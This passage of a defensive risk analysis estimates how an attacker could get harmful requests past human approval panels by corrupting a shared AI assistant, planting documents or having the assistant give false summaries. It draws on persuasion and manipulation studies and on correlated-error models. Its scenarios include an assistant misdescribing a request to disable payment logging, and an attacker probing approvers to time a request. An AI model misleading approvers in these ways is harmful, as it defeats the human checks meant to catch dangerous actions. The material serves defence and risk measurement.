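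Evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections is similar. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages and reported that 1.7% of them replied, of whom only 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also judges the real-world reach of AI persuasion to be much lower than the experiments suggest. The likely reason, given by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, is that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

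People also dislike the idea of such approaches. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 3,600 people in the United States and Britain descriptions of campaign outreach that aimed either to inform or to persuade, conducted by either a human or a chatbot. Respondents found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their autonomy, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. Their willingness to take part did not fall in the same way. However, they were reacting to a description, not an actual conversation, and they were told about the chatbot, which an attacker would be unlikely to disclose.

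All this evidence concerns strangers approaching people who have no reason to listen. It justifies a very low r for cold messages but has little bearing on an assistant that approvers open themselves. An example in Linch's article shows how much the setting matters. Researchers covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, and the accounts seem to have changed many of them. Nobody had to agree to talk to a bot, because the bots had joined a conversation people were already having.

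Hackenburg and colleagues name several limits on the reach of persuasive AI, and an approver pool weakens some of them:

- Platforms control who gets in, through logins and identity checks. That keeps an outsider away from a company's assistant, but not an insider, the supplier, or text inside a document that an approver uploads.
- People may dismiss arguments that they recognise as coming from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think the evidence for this is weak so far, because labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive.
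- People have limited attention and settled opinions. Approvers have settled opinions too, but they are paid to give a request their attention.
- The experimental conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying for the time. Someone who has to understand a 40-page request by the afternoon may spend longer than that with an assistant without any encouragement.
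- The participants had chosen to take part, and people who would refuse might respond differently. Some approvers will refuse to use an assistant at all, and a usage log will show who they are.

They also point out that exposure varies far more across digital content than the persuasive effect of each exposure does. If that holds for approvers, misjudging who sees the material will usually distort the estimate more than misjudging how convincing it is.

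### An inventory for the sixty approvers

Suppose the organisation with 60 approvers finds three channels an attacker could plausibly change: a trade newsletter, a shared folder of risk assessments, and the employer's assistant. It leaves out cold messages because, at the response rates above, they would add at most one person. It deals with the request document separately.

Each channel gets a low, a middle and a high figure. For the newsletter, these might be the number of people who can say what the last main story was, the number who opened the issue, and the number who subscribe. The newsletter and folder figures below are invented to show the method. The assistant figures apply the Pentagon's rates to 60 people.

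| Channel | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade newsletter | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Shared folder | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| Employer's assistant | 10 | 34 | 40 |
| Reached by at least one | 22 | 45 | 54 |
| Reach (r) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Adding up a column would count some people twice. The fourth row assumes instead that using one channel tells you nothing about whether a person uses another. The chance that an approver escapes all three is then the product of the chances of escaping each, and

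r = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

In the middle column this is 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.43, or about 0.76, which comes to 45 people after rounding.

The assumption is doubtful, since people who read a lot of one thing tend to read a lot of others. If everyone who opens the newsletter or the folder also uses the assistant, the middle figure falls to 34 people, or 0.57 of the pool. If the three groups overlap as little as possible, the attacker can reach all 60. An organisation that has the names can measure the overlap by comparing the lists, and should, because the overlap alone can change r almost as much as the choice between the low and high columns.

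With the earlier conversion rate of 0.6 and base rate of 0.02, the chance that all three panel members approve is about 1.3% at the low estimate, 9.4% at the middle one and 15.9% at the high one. These figures assume that the attacker can change all three channels. An attacker who can change only the newsletter reaches 12 people and succeeds about 0.25% of the time, while one who can change only the assistant reaches 34 and succeeds about 4.2% of the time. Because the assistant accounts for most of the risk, the organisation should check its figures for that channel first. If it wants to keep some approvers off a channel, it should consider the assistant.

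The remaining channel is the request document, which has a reach of 1 because every panel member reads it. It mainly affects people no other channel reaches, by raising their chance of approving above the base rate. If a well-written document would win over one in ten of these people, 0.10 replaces 0.02 in the formula, and the middle estimate rises from 9.4% to 10.7%.

A requester with no access to the newsletter, the folder or the assistant can still use the route tested in the research papers. If the assistant repeats the document's slant to the 34 people who use it, as convincingly as in the other examples, and the remaining 26 read the document themselves, the harmful request goes through about 5.6% of the time.

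## Estimating how far influence changes an approver's decision

The conversion rate, s, is harder to estimate than reach. An organisation can count who opened a newsletter, but it can't log how many of those readers would then approve something harmful. No published experiment seems to have measured this for people whose job is to approve requests. Researchers have measured how far AI systems shift the opinions, donations and quiz answers of online survey participants, but a designer has to judge how much of that effect would carry over to a panel of approvers.

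Most of these experiments measure a rise, whereas the panel calculation needs a rate. Researchers expose one random group to the influence, give a control group something neutral, ask everybody the same question and subtract one result from the other. If 50% of the control group support a policy and 60% of the exposed group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. The simplest way to get s is to add the effect to the base rate, b:

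s = b + effect

If b is 5% and the effect is 10 points, s is 15%. This assumes that an effect found on a question that divides people roughly in half would be as large on one where hardly anyone starts out saying yes.

### What one conversation can do

The largest effects come from conversations in which an AI openly argues for something. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In their experiments on opinions, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who was trying to change that rating. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical. The table shows the average shift compared with the control group.

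| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Survey workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, against the survey workers and debaters | 13.9 |

The human debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a £1,000 prize. With a coaching tool, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

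The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

This matters if the system that wants approval also answers the panel's questions, because the organisation can limit how much it writes and how fast. The limit would have to be tight. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, reports that an AI told to be brief wrote about half as many words with no detectable loss of effectiveness. Even under Hackenburg and colleagues' much tighter limit, the AI moved people about as far as a coached champion debater did.

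The form of a message also affects how far it shifts opinions. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which a conversation with an AI shifted opinions by about 10 points out of 100, which was 41% to 52% more than a single written message, depending on the model. On those figures, a written message would shift opinions by about 7 points, so an organisation should not assume that a planted article converts approvers at the same rate as an assistant that can answer objections.

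People also seem to resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many participants in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which left little point in disputing it. An approver may accept an account of a request from an AI assistant that they would challenge if it came from a colleague.

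Results on yes-or-no questions are the most useful for a panel. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted any support for a policy as a yes, and opposition or indifference as a no. A conversation with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a real campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, with an older model, found no significant difference between an AI and campaign videos. An estimate of s therefore goes out of date as models improve.

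### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An attacker who has altered a workplace assistant usually can't make approvers sit through a debate. Approvers open the assistant for their own reasons, so the attacker has to wait for the subject to come up.

Kalla tested something very close to this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

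The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a thirtieth of the usual spread in people's answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. If the groups were of similar size, 0.034 is close to the smallest effect the experiment could distinguish from zero, so the true effect could be zero or two or three times as large.

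Of these experiments, Kalla's comes closest to influence through a shared assistant, because participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, as staff would, and did not know that it favoured one side. An attacker could plausibly keep an alteration in place for that long before submitting a request. The result suggests that a slow background campaign to make approvers more sympathetic, for example towards looser security rules, would achieve very little.

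The 1-point average covers everyone who had the altered chatbot, and some of them may hardly ever have mentioned economic policy. It therefore already partly accounts for reach, which the formula for the compromised share counts separately. An organisation that multiplies the average by reach will count part of reach twice and underestimate the risk.

An approver also makes the decision under different conditions from Kalla's participants. Few people need their chatbot's help to decide what they think about an economic policy, and most have heard the arguments before. An approver who joined the panel ten minutes ago may know nothing about the request and ask the assistant to explain it. The assistant then discusses the request every time, just before the decision, and the approver has no earlier opinion to overcome.

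Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good argument about voters, but an organisation can create such conversations itself by requiring panel members to question the AI system that is asking for permission. Every member then goes through the kind of exchange that produced the 21 points.

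### Is any of this visible outside experiments?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, the effects should have appeared in the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. Polls then underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what Tadepalli would expect if the advertisements had worked. Tadepalli also cites the poor results of AI text messages and covert influence operations.

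The election result is weak evidence about how well conversations persuade people. Most of that money went on advertisements, which can't respond to a person's doubts, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli gives a more useful explanation for the gap. Participants in an experiment pay attention, read long, orderly paragraphs from the AI and trust it by default. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", and thinks that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their views very strongly.

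Someone who asks a workplace assistant about a request is in much the same position, and has some reason to trust a tool their employer chose. Tadepalli also leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform, and an attacker who has altered the assistant has roughly that kind of control.

The experiments and the election evidence are compatible, and the channel determines which to rely on. A designer should assume an effect near zero for a planted article or an unexpected message. The experimental figures are more relevant for an assistant that panel members question about the request itself, while Kalla's small effect fits an assistant that only mentions the subject in passing.

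### Agreeing and acting

Approving a request is an action, and the approver's name goes on it. Most persuasion experiments only ask people what they think.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to people in Britain for about seven minutes on average, to persuade them to sign a real petition. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

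How much a conversation changed people's support for a petition barely predicted how much it increased signing. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero. Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, against nearly 24 for the best strategy. All eight strategies fell within that narrow range, which left little variation for opinions to predict, so that correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the two effects are unrelated. Still, a survey of approvers' opinions after an attack could miss a change in what they would sign.

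The conversations changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If approvals work the same way, the attacker's best targets are approvers who already lean towards approving the request. There may be many of them when the request is borderline, but there are few when nearly everyone would refuse it.

In the donation experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' work on expert persuaders, the AI's advantage over humans depends on the outcome measured. After talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and the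 rest of the gap came from donors giving more. An approver either approves a request or doesn't, so the 6-point difference is the better guide to the AI's advantage over a human persuader.

Google DeepMind researchers studied decisions closer to those that organisations make. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model, Gemini 3 Pro, a hidden goal, and in one version also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. The control group read information cards that favoured the same side. Afterwards participants could commit to an action in principle and then put money behind it.

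The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should test manipulation in the setting that concerns them. For an approval scheme, that means testing its own approvers with its own kind of request. The study also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so an organisation can't estimate s by searching the assistant's logs for flattery or false urgency.

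### Misinforming an approver

Suppose an attacker asks to switch off the activity log on a payments server for a weekend so they can move money without a record. The attacker could try to persuade approvers that logging matters less than they think, but it would be easier to have the assistant describe the request as routine maintenance that leaves the log running.

A persuaded approver understands the request and has come to find it acceptable. A misinformed approver applies the same standards as before to a false description, and so approves a request they would refuse if they understood it. Kalla's experiment tracked a change in opinion, so it doesn't measure the effect of misinformation, which can lead someone to approve without changing their opinion.

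The highest possible conversion rate is therefore much higher for misinformation than the persuasion experiments suggest. If an approver believes that a harmful request is an ordinary one, they approve it as often as they approve ordinary requests. Write a for that rate and q for the share of approvers who rely on the false summary without checking the original. Then:

s = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose approvers pass 95% of ordinary requests and 5% of harmful ones that they understand. If one in five relies on the summary, the chance that an approver passes a harmful request, s, is 23%. If half do, s is 50%, and if everyone does, it is 95%. The organisation can roughly estimate q, the share who rely on the summary, by checking how often approvers open the original document before they vote, although some may open it without reading it.

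Experiments on wrong advice suggest that q could be large. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. In the early conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

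When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned whom to trust. By the end, advisers with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people did not work out which advisers were unreliable. Advisers that had been wrong every time persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for advisers that had always been right.

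Approvers are usually like the group without feedback. If a request they approved turns out to be harmful, they may hear about it months later or never, and they are unlikely to connect it with the assistant's summary. An organisation could provide feedback by giving approvers practice requests and then showing them where the assistant went wrong.

The 48% probably overstates the risk for approvers who know their field. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and the researchers had picked hard questions. A test group answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. When participants were already very confident, the adviser found it easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood, but that advantage did not appear when they were unsure. An approver who has handled fifty similar requests is better protected than one who gets an unfamiliar request,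 but an attacker who can choose what to request will choose something unfamiliar.

AI also seems able to persuade people of things that aren't true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the ones promoting the theory as more informative. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

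Those safeguards work only against some attackers. An attacker who controls the assistant's instructions will leave out the instruction to be accurate. One who has placed a false risk assessment in the files the assistant searches doesn't need the assistant to lie knowingly, because it will summarise the document as if it were true. However, Costello and colleagues found that conversations promoting a conspiracy had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants then wrote, while conversations arguing against it had a large effect. People may be more careful about what they put their name to than about what they privately believe, which is a reason to have approvers write their own justification.

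An assistant can mislead someone without making a false statement. In a University of Washington study, biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by reframing the topic (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*, 2025). An assistant could describe the payments request accurately but spend four paragraphs on how much the maintenance will save and one clause on the log.

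Advice can also change what people do without changing what they understand. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget with an AI assistant, which generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their spending, but their understanding of the economics stayed about the same. An approver who asks an assistant whether to approve a request may likewise follow the answer without understanding the reasons.

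### From survey points to a panel of three

Still assuming that the three panel members decide independently, a base rate of 5% means that a harmful request passes 0.0125% of the time without an attack.

The next table adds the effects from Kalla's experiment and the two misinformation cases, in which half or all of the approvers rely on a false summary. One column shows the results if the influence reaches the whole pool. The other shows the results if it reaches only the 34 approvers who would have used the assistant at the Pentagon's rates, while the remaining 26 stay at 5%.

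| Influence | s | Request passes, all 60 reached | Request passes, 34 of 60 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |
| Eight weeks of quiet argument (+1 point) | 6% | 0.022% | 0.017% |
| One openly persuasive conversation (+21 points) | 26% | 1.8% | 0.48% |
| False summary, half rely on it | 50% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| False summary, all rely on it | 95% | 86% | 18% |

The quiet argument nearly doubles the risk but leaves it tiny. The open conversation multiplies it by about 140, and a false summary that half the approvers rely on multiplies it by 1,000. Because the panel's risk depends on the cube of s, modest differences in s change the result greatly, and so do errors in estimating it. If the organisation estimates s at 50% but the true value is 60%, the request passes 21.6% of the time instead of the expected 12.5%.

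Survey figures are only a stand-in for approvals. A survey participant can move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" without consequences, and in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments that counts as a change from no to yes. An approver who changes from no to yes takes responsibility for what follows, which should make them harder to move. But each panel member knows that two other people are checking the same request, which may make them less careful. Survey participants also answer within minutes of the conversation, while an approver may decide weeks later, when much of the effect may have faded.

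The base rate is a bigger problem for the arithmetic. An effect of 21 points on a question that divides opinion won't necessarily be 21 points on a request that 95% of approvers would refuse. Suppose instead that approvers' willingness to approve follows a bell curve, and only those beyond a certain line say yes. If 5% start beyond the line, moving everybody 0.36 standard deviations towards it raises that share to 9.9%. The panel then approves 0.1% of the time, about an eighteenth of the 1.8% in the table. The quiet argument's effect shrinks as well, giving a conversion rate of 5.4% and a panel risk of 0.015%.

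The bell curve is probably the better guide when a request is plainly dangerous, because few approvers are close to saying yes. It is only a rough guide, though. On a true bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations can move at most about 14% of people across any threshold, but Kalla found a change of 21 points on the policy question. Simple addition may be more accurate when a request looks borderline, and an attacker has good reason to make it look that way.

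### Testing one's own approvers

An organisation can replace these borrowed figures by testing its own approvers. It writes a request that any approver who understood it ought to refuse, and makes sure that approving it has no effect. A random half of the pool sees the request with an accurate summary from the assistant, and the other half sees it with a misleading one. The approval rate in the first group estimates b, and the rate in the second estimates s. Staff should know that the organisation runs such exercises, as many companies do with fake phishing emails, but not which requests are part of one.

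The choice of control group determines what the experiment measures. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their experiment measured how much the conversation added to the effect of reading slanted material. An organisation that wants to know the whole effect of a corrupted assistant should give its control group an accurate summary. If it is mainly worried that the assistant will repeat a requester's slant, it could give both groups the same slanted document and let only one group use the assistant.

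The size of the pool limits what a test can show. Suppose that the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The groups then need to be roughly this large, starting from a base rate of 5%:

- about 17 people each, if a false summary raises approvals to 48%
- about 50 each, if an open conversation raises them to 26%
- more than 8,000 each, if quiet argument raises them to 6%

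Two groups of 30 from a pool of 60 are large enough to detect the effect of a false summary, but not quite large enough to detect the effect of an open conversation. Repeating the exercise with different requests over a year would help, although four answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of four people. No organisation of this size could measure an effect as small as Kalla's on its own staff, but such an effect barely changes the panel's risk.

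If none of the 30 approvers who saw the misleading summary approved the request, the true conversion rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, a panel of three would pass about one harmful request in 1,200. That may be acceptable for a payment but too high for a weapon.

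## Allowing for approvers who are misled together

Multiplying the approvers' individual chances of approving gives the chance that they all approve only if their mistakes are independent. They rarely are when the same assistant or story has influenced everybody. Whether the first panel member falls for a story or sees through it, the other two will probably do the same.

Suppose an attacker alters the shared assistant so that it tells all 60 approvers that a supplier passed a security audit it actually failed. One time in ten, nobody in the organisation knows about the failure, and 80% of the approvers would approve the harmful request. The other nine times, somebody mentions the failure in the staff chat, and only 13.3% would approve it. On average, 20% of the pool would approve the request (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 13.3%).

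With s = 0.2, the independent formula gives a 0.8% chance that all three panel members approve, but the true chance is 5.3%. In the one campaign in ten where the failure stays unknown, all three approve 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the other nine, where the news is out, they do so only 0.24% of the time. The weighted average is 0.1 × 51.2% + 0.9 × 0.24%, or 5.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the campaigns where the failure stays unknown.

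Even the 5.3% figure applies only if the attacker submits the request without knowing how the campaign went. An attacker who can read the staff chat, or who has the assistant ask a few approvers what they know about the supplier, can submit if nobody has noticed and drop the plan otherwise. A request submitted that way passes 51% of the time.

### Formulas for two approvers and for three

Write μ for the conversion rate averaged over all the ways a campaign might turn out. The correlation between approvers, ρ, is 0 if one approver's decision gives no information about another's and 1 if they always decide alike. For two yes-or-no decisions, it is the amount by which the chance of two approvals exceeds μ², divided by the largest amount by which it could exceed it, which is μ(1 − μ). Rearranging gives the chance that both approve:

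μ² + ρμ(1 − μ)

In the audit example, two approvers both approve 8% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. The excess of 4 percentage points is a quarter of the largest possible excess, 16 points, so ρ is 0.25.

The figure for pairs doesn't settle how often three people all approve. For that, a designer has to assume something about how the conversion rate varies from one campaign to the next. A common choice, the beta-binomial model, lets the rate fall anywhere between 0 and 1 instead of taking one of two values. The average is still μ, and a larger ρ means a wider spread. The chance that all three approve is then:

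μ × [μ + ρ(1 − μ)] × [μ(1 − ρ) + 2ρ] / (1 + ρ)

With μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the three factors are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.57, and their product is 5.0%. The first is the chance that the first member approves. The second is the chance that the next member approves after the first has, which is higher because one approval is a sign that the campaign is going well. The third is higher still because two approvals are a stronger sign.

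The choice of model matters less than the correlation. With the audit example's figures, μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, the beta-binomial formula gives 4.2% and the two-case calculation gave 5.3%. Both are far above the 0.8% expected if approvers were misled independently.

| Average conversion rate (μ) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125% | 0.16% | 0.82% | 1.8% | 5% |
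| 20% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 16% | 24% | 31% | 50% |

Correlation multiplies the risk most when approvers seem hardest to fool. A correlation of 0.3 roughly doubles the risk when half the pool would approve, but multiplies it by about 65 when only one in twenty would. The last column is an upper limit because three approvals can't be more likely than one, so even a designer who doesn't know ρ can say that the risk is no higher than μ.

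Correlation also weakens the usual remedy of adding approvers. If approvers with μ = 0.2 were independent, going from three members to six would cut the risk from 0.8% to 0.006%. With ρ = 0.3, the same increase cuts it only from 5.0% to 1.7%.

### When the draw separates people who share a mistake

If everyone in the pool has used the same misleading assistant, random selection doesn't reduce the correlation between approvers, because ρ is the same for every panel of three the organisation could draw. Adding more people who use that assistant doesn't change ρ either.

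Random selection helps when the cause of the error is local to a team. Suppose that in the earlier arrangement of 20 teams of three, each team always follows its leader's account of a request, and each leader independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. Inside a team ρ is 1, so an organisation that sends the request to a whole team approves it 20% of the time. If the organisation draws three individuals at random instead, any two of them have about a 3.4% chance (2/59) of coming from the same team. The average correlation between drawn members falls from 1 to 0.034, and the chance that all three approve falls to 1.1%, close to the 0.8% for independent approvers.

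The correlation between two drawn approvers is the correlation within a group multiplied by the chance that both come from the same group, so random selection reduces correlation more when groups are small. If the pool consists of two offices of 30, each with its own news and gossip, two drawn approvers come from the same office 49% of the time. With ρ = 0.3 within each office and μ = 0.2, the risk is about 2.5%. That is half what it would be if the whole panel came from one office, but still three times what it would be if approvers were misled independently.

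### Voters who never speak to each other

Organisations often keep approvers apart, for example by having them vote without seeing each other's answers, but this isn't enough to make them independent. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, a paper on Condorcet's jury theorem, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government asking a group of economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and preventing all contact between them. The economists still read the same public figures and use the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. In the extreme case, "either all get it right or all get it wrong".

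The request document is an obvious common cause of this kind for an approval panel. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical Condorcet jury theorem requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In many expert panels, and arguably in every courtroom, the latest common cause is the evidence they all saw.

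Once all the shared influences are fixed, the votes are independent. In the audit example, if nobody knows about the failure, the chance that three approvers all approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. Multiplying is therefore right for any one campaign, and the mistake is to multiply approval rates averaged over all campaigns. But Condorcet's theorem also needs each voter to be right more often than not, and that fails exactly when the shared influence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, because each assumption is plausible, but the two are almost never plausible for the same set of facts.

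A theorem that allows for approvers being misled together gives a weaker guarantee than Condorcet's. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the shared evidence points the right way. In the audit example, a panel of three deciding by majority approves the harmful request 13.3% of the time. A panel of 101 lowers that to about 10%, and no larger panel can do better, because one campaign in ten has won over most of the pool.

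Krishna Ladha did much of the early work on this in the 1990s. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), he worked out how competent voters must be on average, given how dependent they are, for a majority to beat a typical single voter. In later work he treated votes as independent once some shared but uncertain quantity, such as a common source of information, is fixed. The beta-binomial model does the same, with the campaign's conversion rate as the uncertain quantity. Ladha also showed that groups that err in opposite directions can improve a majority even if some of their members are badly informed.

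The model closest to a panel with one assistant is an older one, in which every voter copies the judgement of an "opinion leader" with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into covariances and correlation coefficients, so that results from one approach can be used in the other. In the simplest version, where the leader is as likely to be wrong as anybody else, the correlation between two voters is the square of the copying probability. If approvers follow the assistant half the time, ρ is 0.25. With μ = 0.2, a panel of three then approves 4.4% of the time, close to the results from the other two models.

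### Do people who use the same assistant make the same mistakes?

The evidence is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews the worry about "algorithmic monoculture", where many people's decisions become correlated because they depend on the same model. In one experiment it cites, ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories as a whole more alike. Writing similar stories is quite different from making the same wrong decision, though.

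An experiment on moral dilemmas suggests that people who agree with an AI are more likely to mean it than people who agree with colleagues. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared what participants said aloud with what they wrote on individual forms. Spoken answers differed sharply from written ones in 56% of cases among people who had faced pressure from a human group, but in under 3% among people who had heard an AI's answers. A secret ballot would therefore reveal much of the hidden dissent on a panel that had given in to a domineering colleague, but almost none on a panel that an assistant had convinced.

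The study most like an approval panel points the other way. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees judge whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. Some had an AI's help during a training workshop, some while judging the scans, some both times and some never. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group, took the majority verdict, and compared it with what three independent people of the same ability would have achieved. The shortfall was:

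- 5.1 percentage points for trainees who never had the AI
- 6.4 points for those who had it only in training
- 2.3 points for those who had it only while judging
- 2.0 points for those who had it both times

So sharing an AI at the moment of decision made the committees behave more like independent people, which is evidence against the idea that people who share an assistant will all make the same mistake. But nobody had tampered with this AI, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the average combines those scans with the five it got wrong. An attacker's request is always comparable to one of those five. On the five scans, trainees who had the AI's advice still disagreed with it about two thirds of the time, which is encouraging for organisations whose approvers look at the evidence themselves.

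The training result is less clear. Trainees who learned with the AI and then judged without it shared fewer errors than those who never had it. On average, about 41 of the 83 others in the group shared a trainee's mistake, compared with 47 among those who never had the AI. Their committees were also more accurate (73.3% against 70.5%), but gained less from voting together than independent people of the same ability would have. Switching off the assistant on the day of an important vote may not undo what approvers learned from it.

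Two further studies did not find convergence. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), people's posts in an online discussion became less alike when AI agents joined in, with average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. The discussion was public, so people could react against the agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had absorbed language models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found no sign of this that general movement towards the truth couldn't explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

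### Whether different assistants would make approvers independent

Giving approvers different assistants keeps them independent when the attacker has altered only one of the assistants. A slanted document or planted news story is harder to deal with, because every approver's assistant will read it and different models mostly fall for the same things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The more accurate the two models, the more errors they shared, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on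 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would, close to the 7.4 that the pair formula gives for an error rate of 8%.

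Those figures allow a rough estimate for a panel of three. Suppose each member does what an assistant recommends, and an assistant recommends approving a harmful request 8% of the time. If all three members use the same assistant, the request passes 8% of the time. If they use three different assistants with a correlation of 0.56, the beta-binomial formula gives 3.5%. Independent assistants would give 0.05%. Using different assistants more than halves the risk, but leaves it about 70 times as high as it would be if assistants from different suppliers were independent.

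Using models from different suppliers also doesn't reliably produce different judgements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between the strongest models and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so an approver who used one would judge more independently but much less accurately.

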